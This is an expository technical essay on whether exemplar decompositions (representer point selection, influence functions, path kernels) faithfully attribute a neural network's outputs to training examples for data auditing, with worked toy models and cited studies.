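# Whether exemplar decompositions of ordinary neural networks are faithful enough for data auditing

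## What a data audit asks, and three meanings of faithful

Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples influence a machine-learning model's behaviour. One family of methods rewrites a trained neural network's output as a sum with one term per training example, called an exemplar decomposition. Data auditors, who check datasets for wrong labels and material planted by attackers, treat the size of each term as a sign of how much the network relies on that example. Whether this is justified depends on the sense in which the sum is faithful to the network, and "faithful" can mean at least three different things.

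Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, examined an animal image classifier's mistakes on antelopes. The classifier mislabeled 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For a given prediction, their method, representer point selection (RPS), gives each training image a value that is positive if the image raises a class's score and negative if it lowers it. For all 12 mistakes, the same four training images were among those that lowered the "antelope" score most. All four show antelopes but are labeled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels taught the network to suppress "antelope" whenever a small antelope appears with something bigger.

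An auditor with those four images could correct their labels, look for other images with the same fault, or report that the network answered "deer" because of them. If she suspected sabotage, she could try to find out who supplied them. She could also delete them, but she would first want to know whether that would remove the antelope errors. Yeh and colleagues suggest cleaning such images out of the dataset or letting one image carry several labels, but they don't report retraining the network without the four. The diagnosis is plausible, but whether the four images caused the 12 errors remains open.

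### What an ordinary network keeps

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers, each of which does arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. For a classifier it helps to cut the chain just before the end. Everything before the cut turns an input x, say a photograph, into a list of numbers, the last-layer features f(x). The final linear layer multiplies that list by a matrix W with one row per class:

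$$z(x) = W f(x)$$

The entries of z are the logits, the network's raw scores for the classes. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. Training adjusts W and the parameters that produce f to lower the training loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the training labels.

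An ordinary network keeps only its parameters after training. The training photographs shaped those parameters, but the network has no separate record of each photograph. Deleting the training set from the disk would not change any prediction.

An exemplar decomposition brings the examples back in on paper. Its general form is

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, K(x, x_i)$$

where the sum runs over the n training examples. K is a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their feature vectors: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. In RPS the vectors are the last-layer features. The number α_i is the representer weight of training example i (a classifier has one for each class), and it is the same for every test input. The product of weight and similarity is the representer value, that example's term in the sum. A large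 term needs both factors. A heavily weighted zebra photograph contributes next to nothing to a prediction about a truck if the two have nearly orthogonal features.

RPS obtains its weights from a representer theorem, which expresses a trained model as a weighted sum over its training data. For example, a model with one parameter, w, outputs wx for input x. It is trained on two identical examples, each with input 1 and target 1, by minimising the sum of the squared errors plus a small penalty of 0.01w². The minimum is at w = 2/2.01, or about 0.995. The derivative is zero there, and rearranging that equation gives w as a sum of two weights, one per example. Each weight is the example's remaining error, 1 − w, divided by 0.01, or about 0.4975. The model's output for a test input of 1, about 0.995, is therefore exactly the sum of two equal terms, one from each example.

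Auditors usually compare such sums with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less in training. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out, the effect on the loss L at a test example of giving extra weight to a training example z is

$$-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

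where the ∇L terms are gradients with respect to the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing one example out of n changes its weight by −1/n, so multiplying the formula by −1/n gives an estimate of what retraining without it would do, at a fraction of the cost. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model that has reached its minimum, and deep networks generally satisfy neither condition.

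Self-influence is the estimated influence of a training example on its own loss. A high value suggests that the network fits the example mostly because it trained on it, with little support from similar examples. Mislabeled examples tend to have high self-influence, so label checkers rank examples by it. The software library for attribution *dattri* (2024) describes this use. Rare but correct examples can also have high self-influence. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, by Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, therefore treats such signals as ways to find both mislabeled and anomalous samples.

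### Three senses of faithful

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, treats usefulness to people and accuracy about the model as separate properties that need separate tests. Faithfulness concerns accuracy about the model, but it could mean three things when the explanation is a sum over training examples.

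*Output agreement* means that the sum gives the same outputs as the network. Anyone with both can check this by running them on a batch of inputs and comparing the logits or probabilities.

*Removal effect* means that an example's term matches the change caused by retraining the network without that example. The usual measure is leave-one-out influence. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines it as the loss on a test input after training without the example, minus the loss after training on the full set. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same difference as the ground truth for attribution. A representer value is part of a logit, not of a loss, so a fair test either measures the change in the logit or compares only the order of the examples.

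This definition is hard to apply in practice because training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give different networks. According to *f-INE*, a statistical framework for influence under this randomness, the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. The sensible target is then an average over runs, which takes a lot of compute. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ requires at least on the order of 1/σ² trained models, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

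*Stored use* means that the model keeps the example and retrieves it when making a prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, finds the stored examples closest to the input and predicts from their labels. Some neural networks are also built to predict from stored examples. An ordinary network is not, and a decomposition computed after training doesn't change how it makes predictions.

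The two-example model shows that output agreement and removal effect are different. Its sum is exact, and each copy has a term of 0.4975. Retraining without one copy moves the minimum to 1/1.01, about 0.990, so the output falls by 0.005, roughly a hundredth of the missing copy's term. The drop is small because the remaining copy's term grows to make up most of the loss. Conversely, the two removal effects correctly measure what removing each copy does, but they add up to about 0.01, far from the output of 0.995.

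Removal effect and stored use can each hold without the other. Suppose the model had only one copy to train on. Removing it and retraining would move the output from 0.990 to zero, even though the trained model consists of one number and contains no examples. Now suppose a classifier takes a vote among the five nearest stored photographs, and all five show horses. If one is deleted and the sixth nearest also shows a horse, the vote is still five to nothing, even though the classifier had used the deleted photograph.

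Output agreement and stored use can each occur without the other. The exact sum over two copies matches the output of a model that holds neither copy. A network might also fetch stored examples and pass them through further nonlinear layers. It then uses the examples, but the weights with which it fetched them need not add up to its output.

Such gaps also appear outside toy models. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks whose origin they had recorded. They scored the tasks with several attribution methods, removed the top-scoring ones and retrained from scratch. They then measured performance on 22 real datasets by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Removing the 5 percent of tasks that an influence-function estimate ranked highest lowered the score by 0.013, compared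 with 0.002 for random removal, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random subsets. When they removed 10 percent of the tasks, chosen by similarity of internal representations, the model scored slightly higher (by 0.005) than after random removal. This result is relevant to exemplar decompositions because similarity is one of the two factors in every representer value.

They also found that when the behaviour being traced was reliance on spurious cues, TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over saved stages of training, was better than influence functions at picking out tasks with a planted cue. Such tasks appeared in its top 5 percent at 1.81 times the base rate, against 1.60 for influence functions. Yet among the tasks that carried the cue, removing those TracIn ranked highest did less damage relative to random removal (0.023) than removing those influence functions ranked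 highest (0.030). The differences are small, there were few random controls, and the units were whole tasks rather than single examples. The experiment is still good evidence that one list of training items can match an auditor's expectations better than another while predicting the result of retraining worse.

### What each audit task needs

Ranking suspect labels is the least demanding audit task. A person inspects a list of training examples, starting with the most suspect. Yeh and colleagues order the examples by the size of each one's representer weight for its given label, without using a test input. A false alarm takes only a moment to check, and the ranking is judged by how many real errors the inspector finds per label checked. Auditors can measure this directly by planting errors and looking for them. Strictly, the task doesn't require faithfulness in any of the three senses. A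 list of the examples with the highest training loss might work just as well, though it isn't a decomposition. Promising that the corrections will improve the network requires more, because that is a claim about retraining.

People who build models worry about more than wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners in fields such as health care, hiring and autonomous driving. Developers among them mentioned wrong labels, but also missing data, garbled formats and shifts in the data's distribution. None of the ten was using training-data attribution.

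Explaining one prediction requires at least output agreement, since a sum that gives a different answer from the network explains some other model. Whether output agreement is enough depends on what the auditor claims. It is enough for "These four images have the most negative terms in an exact rewriting of the antelope logit." Most readers will take "The network answered deer because of these four images" to mean that the network would have answered something else without them, so the removal effect must hold too. "The network compared this photograph with those four" is false of an ordinary network, because it would require stored use.

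A physician whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed complained that heat maps over lung images point to a region without explaining why the finding is a collapsed lung and not fluid around it. Negative terms, the examples that pull against a class, are appealing because they at least address that kind of question. One developer in the same study doubted that any single example would be informative in a large dataset and wanted to see collections of relevant data.

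Tracing a poisoned behaviour to its source means finding the training examples that an attacker inserted to make the model misbehave on chosen inputs. This requires the removal effect for groups of examples. An attacker who plants fifty near-copies recreates the two-example model on a larger scale. If any one copy is removed, the rest still cause the misbehaviour, so every single removal effect may be tiny even though removing all fifty ends the attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. The convincing test is to remove the whole named set, retrain, and check whether the misbehaviour is gone. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that some attacks show up clearly in a network's last layer and others only in its first. Output agreement therefore offers little reassurance, because a sum over last-layer features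 can reproduce every logit while giving the auditor no sign of the attacks that show up only in the first layer.

An auditor who wants to know what deleting an example would do needs the removal effect, by definition. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes the general problem as predicting how a model would have behaved after training on a different subset of the data, and mentions a scheme that would pay data suppliers according to their influence on the outputs. *Traceprop* (2026) lists copyright and privacy analysis among the uses of attribution, along with machine unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model. Payments and privacy requests require accurate effect sizes as well as the right ranking of examples. RPS starts at a disadvantage here because it is one of two methods, among the seven Hammoudeh and Lowd compare, that do not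 estimate leave-one-out influence.

Deletion would be easier to account for if a model used stored examples to make its predictions. Removing a photograph from a nearest-neighbour classifier's store has an exact and immediate effect on the classifier's votes, although any network that computed the features may still carry traces of the photograph from training. An ordinary network stays the same after a photograph is removed from its dataset, until someone alters the parameters.

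## The last-layer representer decomposition and what its proof guarantees

An ordinary network doesn't store its training examples, so a sum over them has to be derived from its parameters. RPS derives one from the last layer alone. The derivation takes a few lines of calculus and works however deep the rest of the network is.

### From a zero gradient to a sum over examples

Yeh and colleagues begin with a network that minimises its average training loss plus a penalty on the size of the last layer:

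$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Here L_i is the loss on training example i, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Practitioners often add this penalty, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay, to reduce overfitting.

At a minimum, the gradient of this expression with respect to W is zero. The loss on example i depends on W only through the logits z_i = W f_i, where f_i is short for f(x_i). Let g_i be the gradient of L_i with respect to those logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of L_i with respect to W is then g_i f_iᵀ, and the penalty adds 2λW:

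$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i f_i^{\top} + 2\lambda W = 0$$

Solving for the W that came from the penalty gives

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i f_i^{\top}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, g_i$$

So the last layer is a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Multiplying both sides by the features of any input x splits the logits in the same way:

$$z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, f_i^{\top} f(x)$$

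This is Theorem 3.1 of the RPS paper, and its proof uses no approximations. The two sides are equal for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set, so their derivatives are equal too. Yeh and colleagues use this to split a sensitivity map, which marks the pixels that most affect a logit, into one map per training image. The theorem covers only logits, and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, points out that it is unclear how to use representer values to explain the loss on a test example.

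The name "representer" comes from an older result about kernel methods. *A representer theorem for deep neural networks* (2018) states that, with a kernel chosen in advance and a convex loss, the best penalised fit exists, is unique, and is a combination of kernel functions centred on the training points. A deep network's training problem isn't convex, and finding its global minimum is usually infeasible. But the proof of Theorem 3.1 needs only a stationary point, where the gradient in W is zero, so the decomposition is exact even if the solution is poor.

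In practice the gradient G is never exactly zero, so by the same algebra the sum falls short of the true logits by G f(x)/(2λ). When λ is 0.001, dividing by 2λ multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish training with a more precise optimiser, which they need to run only on W. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a later variant, RPS-LJE, that does not require a stationary point.

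Freezing the earlier layers matters at this stage because, in many networks, those layers could double every feature while W is halved, which would leave all the outputs unchanged and cut the penalty to a quarter. If the penalty falls on W alone, such a network can always lower its objective when it is free to change both, so it never reaches a stationary point with a nonzero W. In effect, the theorem describes a linear classifier on top of fixed features.

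### The weight is a residual

For a classifier trained with softmax and cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), g_i has a simple form. Its entry for class c is the predicted probability p_ic minus y_ic, where y_ic is 1 if c is the example's label and 0 otherwise. Hence

$$\alpha_{ic} = \frac{y_{ic} - p_{ic}}{2\lambda n}$$

The representer weight is the part of the label that the model has failed to fit, divided by 2λn. With n = 50,000 training images and λ = 0.001, the divisor is 100. If the model gives an image labeled "zebra" a probability of 0.70 for zebra, 0.25 for antelope and 0.05 for deer, the image's weights are 0.0030 for zebra, −0.0025 for antelope and −0.0005 for deer.

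An image's label alone determines the signs of its weights, which are positive for that label and negative for every other class. In many image networks the last-layer features are never negative, so the similarities aren't either. In those networks, "inhibitory for antelope" means only that the image has some other label, and the informative part is which of these images have the largest contributions.

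The size of a weight depends on how badly the model fits the example. An image whose label gets a probability of 0.999 has a hundredth of the weight of one whose label gets 0.9, even if the first image strongly influenced the network early in training.

For a softmax classifier trained on the labels, ranking suspect examples by representer weight gives the same order as ranking them by training loss. The weight Yeh and colleagues use is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability of the given label, and the training loss is −log p. Both rise as p falls, so the decomposition adds nothing to label checking.

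### Training on the labels, or refitting to the outputs

RPS has two versions, and the difference matters for an audit. In the label-trained version, training includes the penalty and uses the dataset's labels as targets, as in the derivation above. Madsen and colleagues remark that this could be called an intrinsic method, since it depends on how the model was set up.

Auditors more often receive a network trained without the penalty. They could add the penalty and retrain, but Yeh and colleagues warn that the result might converge to a different solution and behave differently, so it would not explain the original network. Their refit version keeps the features and fits a new last layer to the original network's outputs, with the penalty added. The loss is the cross-entropy between the old and new softmax probabilities. The TracIn paper describes the result as a new model, with the old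 parameters in the lower layers and new ones in the last. The theorem is exact for this new model, but how closely it matches the original network has to be measured.

The weights change meaning as well. With the finished network's probability in place of the label, the formula becomes

$$\alpha_{ic} = \frac{p^{\text{original}}_{ic} - p^{\text{refit}}_{ic}}{2\lambda n}$$

The label y_ic no longer appears in the weights. Both probabilities depend only on the features f_i and the two last layers, so two training images with the same features get the same weights, whatever their labels. A label can affect the weights only through what the network has already fitted. If the network has memorised the wrong label "zebra" for a picture of an antelope, its output is close to "zebra", and the refit reproduces that output. If the network still outputs "antelope" despite the label, the refit treats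 the picture as an antelope, and the weights don't reflect the labelling error.

Yeh and colleagues used the label-trained version to test label checking and the refit version for their animal photographs. In the refit version, a negative "antelope" weight on one of the four mislabeled antelope images means that the original network gives antelope a lower probability on that image than the refit model does. Yeh and colleagues' account of the antelope errors may well be right, but it's an inference from the pictures and their labels, since the weights come from comparing the two models' last layers.

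Since the refit doesn't need labels, it doesn't need the training set either. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) fits a kernel machine to a model's outputs on a dataset that was "potentially, though not necessarily" used to train it. An auditor could refit the last layer on photographs taken after the network was trained and get a sum over those photographs that is just as exact for the refit model. An exact sum over a set of examples is therefore not evidence that the network learned from them.

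There is also a small gap in that a refit can match every probability and still have different logits, because adding the same constant to all the logits leaves softmax probabilities unchanged. The logits usually do differ, because each example's weights sum to zero across the classes. The refit model's logits therefore sum to zero for every input, while an ordinary network's logits need not. A term in the "antelope" logit is meaningful only in comparison with the terms for other classes.

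### A model with three examples

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how much the representer weights leave undetermined. It has one feature and one last-layer weight w, and it outputs w times the feature. The loss is half the squared error, so each representer weight is the label minus the output, divided by 2λn. Here n = 3 and λ = 0.5, so the divisor is 3. The three examples have features 1, 2 and 2 and labels 1, 2 and −2. The third label is wrong and should be 2.

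The squared features add up to 9. The products of feature and label add up to 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, because the −4 from the wrong label cancels most of the 5 from the two correct ones. Setting the gradient to zero gives (9w − 1)/3 + w = 0, so w = 1/12, or about 0.083.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mislabeled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Label | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Model's output | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
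| Label minus output | 0.917 | 1.833 | −2.167 |
| Representer weight α | 0.306 | 0.611 | −0.722 |
| Term for a test input with feature 1 | 0.306 | 1.222 | −1.444 |

The terms add up to 0.083, as the theorem requires. The mislabeled example has the largest weight, so someone checking labels in order of weight would check it first.

To estimate how the mislabeled example affected the model, someone might delete its term, which leaves 0.306 + 1.222 = 1.528. Retraining on the two correct examples gives 0.714. The first figure is too high because the remaining terms are based on residuals from the old fit, in which the wrong label lowered the output. Without the mislabeled example, the model fits the other two better, so their residuals shrink and their weights fall to 0.143 and 0.286.

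Part of the gap is bookkeeping. With two examples, each counts for half of the average loss and no longer for a third. If the divisor stays at three, retraining gives 0.625, a change of 0.542, which is exactly three-eighths of the crossed-out term. For squared loss and a single feature, this follows a general rule:

$$\text{removal effect}_i = \text{term}_i \times \frac{2\lambda n}{2\lambda n + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j^2}$$

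A term comes close to the effect of removing its example only when the penalty outweighs the combined contribution of the other examples. In the earlier model with two identical examples, the penalty contributes only 0.01 while the other copy contributes 1, so removing one copy changed little. In practice, penalties are usually weak and training sets large, so a term normally overstates the effect of removal whenever other examples support the same features.

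With many features, the correction depends on direction as well as size, and influence functions make it with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) writes both influence and representer scores as a loss gradient times a similarity. In the influence function, the similarity is an inner product with the inverse matrix between the two vectors, which gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the data already constrains the model. The representer value uses a plain inner product without this weighting. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of image models that tell individual animals apart, reports representer scores for a probe, a simple predictor fitted to a network's features. It also refits the probe repeatedly, each time leaving out all the images of one animal, because contribution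 and influence on the fit need not be equal.

The refit version uses the model's own outputs, 0.083, 0.167 and 0.167, as targets. The new w is 0.0625, a quarter too small because λ is so large, and the weights are 0.007, 0.014 and 0.014. Example 2 and the mislabeled example have the same feature, so they now have the same positive weight, and the weights don't reveal the error. A deep network could have given those two examples different features and fitted both labels, and their refit weights would then differ.

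### Many sets of weights for one network

Suppose we add 2 to the weight of example 1 and subtract 1 from the weight of example 2, so the weights become 2.306, −0.389 and −0.722. Because the feature of example 2 is twice that of example 1, the two changes cancel, so w is still 0.083 and the prediction for every input is unchanged. Yet example 1 has gone from least important to most important, and the weight of example 2 has changed sign.

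Tsai and colleagues prove the general statement in two steps. Their Proposition 8 shows that the gradient formula gives one valid set of weights, α*, for the best kernel-machine fit to a model's outputs. (Their constant is 1/(nλ) rather than 1/(2nλ) because they write the penalty with a factor of λ/2.) Every other valid set has the form α* + v, where v is any vector that the matrix of pairwise similarities between training examples maps to zero. Proposition 9 shows that the function built from such a v is zero everywhere, not only at the training points. For last-layer features, the condition on v is that the sum of v_i f_i is zero, so v adds nothing to W.

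Many such lists exist. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, the condition is 512 equations in 50,000 unknowns, which leaves at least 49,488 free directions for each class. An auditor can't use the network's outputs to choose among the lists.

RPS does return a single answer, because the loss and the penalty determine it. Tsai and colleagues justify using α* because it captures how sensitive the loss is to the prediction at each training point. That is reasonable, but so is choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still reproduce the model. In the three-example model these are 0.009, 0.019 and 0.019. The mislabeled example again looks like a mild supporter, and the negative weight that revealed the error in the table comes entirely from a part of α that affects no prediction. The useful signal there was the residual, which anyone can compute from the label and the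 output without a decomposition.

Changing the loss changes the decomposition more visibly. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) also retrains the last layer on fixed features, but as a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep the classes apart by a set margin. Only examples in the margin get a nonzero weight, whereas softmax gives every training example some weight because no predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. If an auditor gets a short list of responsible examples from one method and a long tail from the other, they may learn nothing about the network from the difference, because it comes from the choice of loss.

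The penalty can affect the similarities too. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to penalties other than L2. With an L1 penalty, which pushes many parameters to exactly zero, the similarity ignores every feature whose parameter is zero and scales each remaining feature by the size of its parameter. With a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low-rank matrices and is common in recommender systems, the derivation allows two different similarities for the same fitted model. Tsai, Yu and colleagues suggest averaging them, which is sensible, but the fitted model doesn't determine which similarity to use.

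### What the axioms establish

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar also give an argument for such sums that doesn't depend on any particular loss. They list properties that a good example-based explanation should have and work out which explanations have them. Here φ(i → x) is the score of training example i on input x.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the model's output. Self-explanation requires an example with a zero score on itself to have a zero score on everything. The symmetric-zero axiom requires that, if examples i and j both have some effect on themselves and i has none on j, then j has none on i. The symmetric-cycle axiom requires the product of the scores around any loop of training examples to be the same in both directions. Continuity rules out jumps in the score when the test input changes slightly. Irreducibility is a technical condition on determinants, included to ensure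 that the similarity is a proper kernel.

Their Theorem 7 states that the last five properties hold for every training set exactly when

$$\phi(i \to x) = \alpha_i \, K(x_i, x)$$

for some weights α_i and some continuous positive-definite kernel K. They call explanations of this form generalized representers. The cycle axiom does most of the work. If scores have this form, the score of i on j divided by the score of j on i equals α_i/α_j. One can therefore fix the weight of a reference example at 1 and reach every connected example through a chain of such ratios. The cycle axiom guarantees that different chains lead to the same weight, and dividing the weights out leaves a symmetric similarity.

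The theorem has a technical flaw. For a single example, the irreducibility axiom requires the example's score on itself to be nonnegative. The mislabeled example's score on itself is −0.722 × 4, or about −2.89, so taken literally the axioms exclude RPS whenever it produces a negative weight, and a softmax classifier produces one for every class but the label. The condition should presumably apply to the kernel, after the weights have been divided out. With that repair, the theorem is useful because it puts many methods in one family. Tsai and colleagues show that influence functions belong to this family, with the inverse matrix inside the kernel, and that TracIn is close, with a different kernel at each saved stage of training.

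Membership in the family also reveals little about training because the family is so broad. The axioms relate scores to one another and, through efficiency, to the output, but not to retraining or to how the model was produced. In the three-example model, the altered weights 2.306, −0.389 and −0.722 have the required form and add up to the right output, so they satisfy the axioms just as the originals do. The true removal effects (with the divisor held at three) are 0.083, 0.458 and −0.542, which also have the required form. But they add up to zero while the output is 0.083, so the only list that predicts what retraining does violates efficiency. An auditor can use the axioms to discard incoherent scoring rules, but needs evidence about the model's training to choose among the coherent ones.

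### The features came from the same examples

The theorem holds the features at their final values and accounts only for the last linear layer. In a deep network, however, the features are the main thing that training produces, and they depend on the training examples. Removing an example and retraining therefore removes its term from the decomposition, but also changes the weights and features of all the other examples and the features of the test input.

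*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) provides some evidence of how much a last-layer analysis omits. It estimated how much more likely a model is to predict a CIFAR-100 image's label if it trained on that image. Retraining whole ResNet50 networks gave 18,099 images with an increase above 0.25. Retraining only a linear layer on the frozen features of a network trained on the full dataset was 720 times faster but gave only 38. Removing an image from the last layer's training data has little effect when the features already reflect that image. The linear models still found 457 pairs of training and test images with a strong influence, so the last layer carries some information, but the paper reports a large discrepancy between the two sets of influence estimates.

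An auditor cares most about the images a network memorises, since these include mislabelled and odd one-off examples. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tested the common belief that memorisation happens in the last few layers and found that no single layer, including the last, stood out as receiving more influence from memorised examples than from typical ones.

The derivation extends easily to earlier layers, up to a point. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same zero-gradient condition to any matrix W in the network that multiplies the activations h(x) from the layer below. With weight decay on W, W is also a sum over training examples, each contributing a loss gradient times its activations. Multiplying this equation by Wᵀ gives an identity for WᵀW. The paper checks the identity on networks with five hidden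 layers, trained to convergence on two image datasets, and finds that its two sides are highly correlated in every layer.

Earlier layers can also be written as sums over examples, but only the last layer's sum gives the logits, because no nonlinearity follows it. An earlier layer's sum gives the inputs to the next nonlinearity, and there is no general way to carry its terms through the remaining layers and still have one number per example at the end. Each layer also has its own activations and gradients, and therefore its own ranking of examples. RPS reports only the last layer's ranking, but a given example may have had most of its effect through an earlier layer.

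Pretraining makes the omission more obvious. For the animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. Their sum runs over the animal photographs only. The pretraining images helped form every feature vector in the sum but have no term in it, so if an attacker had planted an image among them, it could not have appeared on the auditor's list, whatever the choice of λ, loss or weights.

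## Kernel identities that follow the whole of training

RPS accounts only for the last layer. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a sum over training examples that covers every layer. It adds up how far each example moved the output as the parameters went from their starting values to their final ones.

### The path kernel

Take a network with a single output f(x) and parameters θ. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly moving θ a short step in the direction that lowers the training loss. Domingos idealises this as gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and θ moves continuously:

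$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i'(t)\,\nabla f_t(x_i)$$

Here ∇f_t(x_i) is the gradient of the output for example i with respect to the parameters at time t, and L_i'(t) is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to its output. For half the squared error, L_i' is the output minus the target. By the chain rule, the output for any input x changes at the rate

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = \nabla f_t(x) \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i'(t)\,K_t(x, x_i), \qquad K_t(x, x_i) = \nabla f_t(x) \cdot \nabla f_t(x_i)$$

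K_t is the tangent kernel. It is large when a parameter change that raises the output for x_i also raises the output for x. Integrating from the start of training to its end, and swapping the sum and the integral, gives one term per example:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^T L_i'(t)\,K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$$

The term f_0(x) is the output of the untrained network. Domingos then multiplies and divides each example's term by the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel accumulated over training:

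$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,K_{\text{path}}(x, x_i), \qquad K_{\text{path}}(x, x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$$

$$a_i(x) = -\frac{\int_0^T L_i'(t)\,K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}$$

Unlike the last-layer theorem, this needs neither a penalty nor a stationary point, so it holds at every moment of training.

The weight a_i is the average of −L_i' over training, weighted by the tangent kernel at each moment. The tangent kernel depends on the test input, so a_i does too, unlike a representer weight. Suppose training has two halves, each lasting one unit of time, and −L_i' for some training photograph is 1.0 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. Its tangent kernel with one test photograph is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, and with another test photograph it is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 for both test photographs, but a_i is (3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2)/4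 = 0.8 for the first test photograph and (1 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4 for the second.

### Is it still a kernel machine?

In Domingos's formula, each example's weight and the term added at the end both vary with the input x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, object that such a model can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to quantum neural networks in *The Quantum Path Kernel*. They point out that the path depends on the training data, so it isn't obvious that the path kernel meets the mathematical conditions for a kernel, and they supply a separate proof.

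Weights that change with every test input can't give a single ranking of the training set for label checking, whereas representer weights can.

One defence is to leave the loss derivative inside the integral, so that it becomes part of the similarity and every example has the same fixed weight of −1. When the sign of each example's loss derivative never changes, Chen and colleagues similarly put the sign in the weight and the size in the similarity. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) reply in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the resulting function isn't a kernel. A kernel must give the same value when its two inputs are swapped, and this function doesn't, because the loss derivative comes only from the training example. So in general the formula can't have both a proper kernel and fixed weights.

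It has both when the tangent kernel stays constant during training. K_t then cancels from the fraction, and a_i is a plain average over time. This happens in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Chen and colleagues prove that, with an L2 penalty of strength λ, a network of width m differs from the matching kernel machine by at most the order of ln m/(λ√m). But a constant tangent kernel also means that the network's gradient features don't change during training, so the identity is simplest when the network learns least about how to represent its inputs.

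The dispute hardly matters for explaining a single prediction, because the product of a_i and the path kernel is the same integral whatever we call its factors. The factors are less informative on their own. Incudini and colleagues note that if training continues long after the network has converged, the path kernel accumulates nearly identical contributions from the final stage. The loss derivatives are close to zero by then, so the weights a_i shrink and the products barely change. An auditor should therefore rank examples by this product, not by a_i or the path kernel alone.

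### An exact version for real training steps

Real training takes finite steps, and the gradients change in the course of each one, so Domingos's identity is only approximate for a real network. Bell and colleagues remove the approximation. At step s, gradient descent computes the training gradients once, at θ_s, and then moves the parameters in a straight line to θ_{s+1}. The training gradients stay fixed for the whole step, while the gradient for a test input changes along the line. Averaging the test gradient over the line gives the exact change in the output:

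$$f_{s+1}(x) - f_s(x) = -\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{i,s}'\; \nabla f_s(x_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla f_{s,u}(x)\,du$$

Here ε is the step size, and u runs from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at its end. Adding up all the steps gives the final output.

Each step has its own weights and its own kernel, so the trained network is an ensemble of kernel machines, one per step. A network trained for 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples, with every example used in every step, becomes 10,000 kernel machines with 500 million weights in total. To keep each kernel symmetric, Bell and colleagues tag every input as a training input or not, and use the fixed gradient for training inputs and the averaged one for the rest. The same photograph can therefore have different kernel values as a training image and as a test image. They also set the last layer's parameters to zero at the start, so that the untrained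 network gives the same output for every input.

The calculation requires the parameters and every training example's gradient at every step. Bell and colleagues did this for a small network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data with three classes, and reproduced its outputs to within machine precision. They also tried a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The sum matched that network poorly when they sampled the test gradient at one point per step, as earlier approximations did, but closely when they sampled it at 200 points per step.

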